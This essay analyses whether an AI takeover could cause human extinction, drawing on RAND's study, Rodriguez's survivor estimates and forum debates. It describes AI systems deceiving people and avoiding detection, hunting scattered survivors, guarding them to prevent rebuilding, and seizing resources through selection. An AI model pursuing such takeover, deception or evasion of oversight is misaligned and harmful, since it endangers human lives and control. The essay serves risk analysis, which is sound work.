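Like an AI in Bales's Goldilocks zone, the Spaniards had a reason to keep the people they controlled alive, because they wanted labour and tribute, but this did not always protect those people. McCaa notes that disease and Spanish abuse had nearly wiped out the native population of the Caribbean islands by 1520, and that the colonists replaced their workers by raiding other islands for slaves.

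The survival of the conquered peoples is little reassurance about how an AI would treat humanity, because an AI with automated mines and factories might not need human workers. The conquests also do not show that a small force could exterminate a population scattered across the planet, since neither Cortés nor Pizarro tried to.

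## Whether the survivors of a collapse could be eliminated

The peoples of the Aztec and Inca empires outlived their states, and humanity would probably outlive a global collapse. Even a disaster that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, many of them far from one another. Humanity would die out only if something also killed those survivors or kept them and their descendants from sustaining a population.

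### Three stages on the way to extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each of which people have a chance to block. They can prevent a disaster, contain it before it becomes global, or survive it in enough places to rebuild. The chance that a particular danger causes extinction is then

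p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it causes a disaster, g is the chance that the disaster becomes a global catastrophe, and e is the chance that the catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose these chances are 10, 20 and 1 percent. The risk of extinction is 0.02 percent, or 1 in 5,000. Now suppose society weakens. Governments can no longer organise a joint response, which raises g to 60 percent, and fewer people can feed themselves without machines, which raises e to 10 percent. The risk becomes 0.6 percent, thirty times as high. It is still small, because even in the weakened society nine global catastrophes out of ten leave enough people to carry on. (Few people would board a plane with a 0.6 percent chance of crashing, however.)

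The formula treats the stages separately, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't modelled how one affects another. This can make the risk look too low. If society is equally likely to be strong or weak when the disaster comes, the average risk in the example is 0.31 percent. Averaging each stage first and then multiplying 10 percent by 40 percent and 5.5 percent gives only 0.22 percent, because it ignores that the weak society is both less able to contain the disaster and less able to survive it.

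One catastrophe can also create the conditions for another. The paper's example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at a different airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway. Similarly, two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

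In the last stage, a catastrophe could kill everyone directly if it affected everywhere people can live, if people carried it with them, or if someone deliberately set out to reach every group. It could also end humanity slowly by ruining the environment or destroying an ability that people need in the long run. Collapse might be a slow danger of this kind, because the survivors might never rebuild and might die centuries later in a disaster that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided.

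Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class a hostile AI as an "agency risk", one that deliberately tries to reach everyone. Unlike an asteroid, it can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them.

### RAND's study of extinction by AI

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes its method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill people, or count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

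The team examined three routes. The table combines Vermeer's account with the report passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Route | RAND's conclusion | Main obstacle for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too scattered, and some would probably survive the aftermath |
| Engineered pandemic | Possible, but RAND couldn't determine how likely | Isolated communities would remain, and the AI would have to reach them afterwards |
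| Deliberate overheating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's role in it is unclear | The AI would have to hide a very large industrial effort |

None of these could cause extinction by accident, according to Vermeer. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
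- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

An AI that lacked any of the four would fail. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

A badly handled transition could give AI some of the things on this list. Companies that let AI run their factories would give it control over physical systems, and in an economy that repaired itself, AI would no longer need people to maintain it. People who were exhausted or badly informed would be easier to deceive. The objective of exterminating people would still have to come from somewhere else, so a weakened society is in much more danger of collapse than of extermination.

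AI's dependence on human maintenance also limits what a small push could achieve. RAND expects that a pandemic deadly enough to threaten extinction would shut down the infrastructure AI depends on, so the AI would stop working before it could look for survivors. Automation would remove this limit, which is why Sotala counts it as a danger.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND's test was too demanding. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory adds that an AI might hire people instead of waiting for capable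 robots, and that an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers might use routes other than the three they chose.

The point about time is sound, because RAND's obstacles are hardest to overcome while people are still free to isolate themselves, investigate and fight back. But the Dutch example supports a claim about losing control, which doesn't by itself kill anyone. The Netherlands also regained its independence after five years because foreign armies defeated the occupier. No foreign army could free people under a worldwide AI regime, so their loss of control might well be permanent. Extinction would still require an AI that aimed at it, or was at least indifferent to causing it.

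A commenter on the Observatory's post complained that it offered no concrete strategy that RAND had overlooked. The complaint is fair, but RAND's failure to find an easy method is only modest evidence that none exists. RAND itself says that the overheating route may already refute the team's initial hypothesis.

### How many people would have to survive

Luisa Rodriguez gives the most detailed estimate of what happens to survivors in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). Rodriguez assumes that a catastrophe has already happened and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

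| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 percent | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a severely altered climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 percent | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and a temporarily altered climate | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people before extinction became more likely than survival. A viable population could be even smaller, perhaps 100 to 1,000 people. The 10 million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

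Food stocks and other supplies could last survivors between a year and a decade, which Rodriguez calls the grace period, giving them some time to learn to feed themselves. Many city dwellers would still struggle. The Franklin expedition starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit lived well, and nearly all the men who marched into Florida with Narváez died on the expedition, partly because they didn't know how to live off the land. But one to two billion people now belong to families that farm mainly to feed themselves, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to manage without any modern systems, provided the climate stays much the same. A transition that replaced these farmers with automated farms would remove much of this protection, and people might not notice the loss until the machines stopped.

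The strongest reason for optimism is that scattered groups face different dangers. Suppose 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000 with the same 99 percent risk, the chance is 45 percent. But Rodriguez thinks a group of that size would have at most a 90 percent chance of dying out. At 90 percent, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000.

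These calculations depend more on whether the groups' fates are independent than on the fate of any one group. If there were a 5 percent chance of a further event killing every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 percent, however well the groups coped with local droughts and diseases. Rodriguez recognises this and lists reasons why the groups' fates might be linked, such as a worldwide fall in temperature. Survivors might also avoid one another for fear of infection and stay in groups too small to last.

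Some replies to Rodriguez are more optimistic. One commenter points out that if half of all people died and nothing else changed, the rest would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farmland, so industry would probably not collapse. Food production per survivor didn't break down after the Black Death. Another commenter expects a worse outcome, because workers who feared a deadly disease might abandon the power stations and water systems, and hungry people might hunt edible animals to extinction.

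Another objection is that survivors might regain powerful weapons and use them on one another before they had rebuilt the treaties, armies and courts that restrain their use. Rodriguez calls the work a first step, and parts of it rest on only a few hours of research, so the precise thresholds deserve little weight. The broader conclusion, that killing most people is very different from killing everyone, is much more secure.

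### Whether survivors would rebuild

Survivors who avoid extinction for a generation might still fail to recover. In 2022 Rodriguez published further research, marked as outdated, on whether a collapse could leave humanity without advanced technology for a very long time. Her main worry was extreme climate change, which might leave the planet too hot for easy farming for hundreds of thousands of years. Haydn Belfield reviewed the question in a 2023 book chapter and, in a comment on *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, said he had concluded that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely. *Irrecoverable collapse* warns against assuming that recovery would be automatic.

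Recovery could be slow. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East, although survivors of a modern collapse would start with better crops, scrap metal and books. A slow recovery would leave more time for another disaster to happen. If survivors needed 1,000 years to rebuild and had a 0.01 percent chance each year of being wiped out, their total risk over that period would be about 10 percent.

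The risk of human extinction from natural disasters alone is probably far below 0.01 percent a year. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, mostly in small, scattered groups. At a yearly risk of 0.01 percent, its chance of surviving that long would have been about one in ten trillion. (This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only the descendants of survivors can make the calculation.) A serious danger during the recovery would therefore have to come from something that earlier people didn't face, such as leftover weapons, a lasting change in the climate or AI.

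### If capable AI survives the collapse

An AI that could run without people would make Rodriguez's assumption of independence much less safe. A drought in one valley doesn't affect a village on another continent, but the same AI could hunt people in both places. In the example of 800 groups, each had a 1 percent chance of surviving, so the probability that every group died was 1 in 3,000. If an AI hunted them and cut each group's chance to 0.01 percent, that probability would rise to 92 percent (0.9999^800).

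The optimistic commenter on Rodriguez's post accepts this, and thinks the risk of extinction from war lies mostly in a future with far larger arsenals, including huge numbers of robots that hunt survivors. An AI that could carry out such an enormous campaign would hardly have needed society to be weak.

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no interest in people would kill them for two reasons. It could use the energy and materials they live on, and people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could challenge it. Christiano replied that killing everyone would gain an AI very little, by his guess between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of what humanity produces now is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and other things they care about only slightly. A faint preference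 for keeping people alive, or for getting rid of them, could therefore decide whether the AI kills them.

Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. He was most worried about AI systems fighting one another, because a delay of a few days could then decide who won, and none of them could risk slowing down to avoid harming people. He also thought that a weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to keep control. An AI that had barely defeated a weakened society would have more reason to fear the survivors than an overwhelmingly powerful AI would.

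In the same discussion, Greenblatt first estimated that a takeover by misaligned AI had a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people, and that in two thirds of those cases it would kill everyone. That makes the chance of extinction about 33 percent. He later lowered the first figure from 50 percent to about 20 percent. If the two-thirds figure still applied, the chance of extinction would be about 13 percent. These are rough personal judgements, and they assume that the takeover has succeeded.

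An AI worried about rivals might also leave the survivors alive and prevent them from rebuilding. It could tolerate farming villages indefinitely and act only when somebody tried to restart a chip factory. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them so closely. Another participant in the discussion answered that an advanced AI society could run several AI guards for every human, because the guards would take few resources compared with feeding the person. The collapse would then be irreversible, and people might live under such a regime for thousands of years without recovering the means to end it.

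Even if an AI stopped working in the collapse, survivors might later restart it. A commenter on Rodriguez's analysis suggests that survivors could regain access to nuclear weapons once they got a few basic systems running, and that the same might be true of AGI if it had been invented before the collapse. Survivors would be strongly tempted to restart a machine that could tell them how to grow food or repair a power station. They would also have fewer safeguards than the people who built it, and perhaps nobody who understood how it worked.

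### Extinction without an attack

People could also die out because an AI economy left them without land, energy or food. Each person needs about 2,100 calories a day, however productive the economy becomes, and people who have lost their economic influence can't outbid machines for what they need. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a co-author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, who thinks that extinction could come quickly or gradually and may be more likely than not.

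In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025), a writer on the online forum LessWrong, describes how humans might die out even if the AI transition began well. In this scenario, AI systems are somewhat kind, people can experiment on them safely, defensive technology stops dangerous outbreaks, and the Earth is a protected zone. But nobody has fully solved alignment, and no single authority governs the solar system. Raemon expects most biological humans to die or die out 10 to 80 years later, or to give up their humanity sooner than they would like.

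The argument relies on selection. AI systems can copy and alter themselves, and at least a few will try to get as many resources as possible. Their copies inherit this tendency and come to own more than other systems do. At first this harms nobody, because there are unused asteroids and empty land to claim. Once these run out, a system can grow only by taking what someone else has, and people would be among the weakest owners. Since AI systems might think hundreds or thousands of times as fast as people, their values could drift a long way in a year.

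Raemon compares this to playing *Factorio*, a video game in which a stranded traveller builds factories on an inhabited planet. Raemon tried to spare the native creatures, but the only known oil was under one of their colonies. Leaving them alone meant a long search for oil elsewhere. A game is weak evidence about AI, but empires have often faced the same choice and taken the land. An AI company with a ruthless competitor might not be able to spare the time or resources for such a search.

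The 80-year timetable is less convincing for extinction than for a severe loss. If low birth rates were the only cause and each generation were 60 percent as large as the last, a population of 8 billion would take more than 900 years to fall below 1,000. Extinction within 80 years would require much faster losses, for example because people could no longer buy food or because industry had made the planet uninhabitable. Christiano finds it more plausible that people would die from climate damage caused by very rapid industrial growth than from an AI taking the sun's energy. Raemon is also unsure of the argument and calls both the optimistic assumptions and the 80-year limit very unrealistic.

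Growth would also reduce the share of the AI economy's resources needed to support people. If that economy doubled every year while human needs stayed the same, the share would fall about a trillionfold in 40 years. The most dangerous period might therefore come early, while most industry was still on Earth and competed directly with people for land and electricity. After that, even slightly kind AI systems could easily spare the resources to protect humanity, as long as they remained stronger than any that tried to take the Earth.

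Raemon accepts that such a coalition could solve the problem but thinks it would have to act before selection had replaced its members with systems that no longer cared. One reply suggests that defence might be easier than attack. If nobody could capture a well-defended region, people could keep their home even if they lost the rest of the universe. Another reply suggests that developers might build aligned AI without having proof beforehand that it was aligned. Raemon did not mean to rule this out, so the argument applies only to worlds where AI's early kindness is partial or temporary.

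Others doubt that human control would be enough. One commenter notes that people carried out the colonial conquests Raemon mentions, and that a few humans with obedient AI could treat everyone else just as badly. Another replies that if the powerful first agreed on rules that stopped the most ruthless from seizing everything, they could keep everyone else alive using very little of their resources. But they would have no need to, so this commenter can only hope the rules would require it.

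The same discussion compares humans with other apes. *Homo erectus* competed with cleverer relatives for the same resources and died out. Chimpanzees and gorillas survive in small numbers, partly because they competed less directly with our ancestors and partly because people would be sad to lose them. If AI systems felt that way about humans, they might decide for themselves how much land to leave us, and set aside enough for a few million people.
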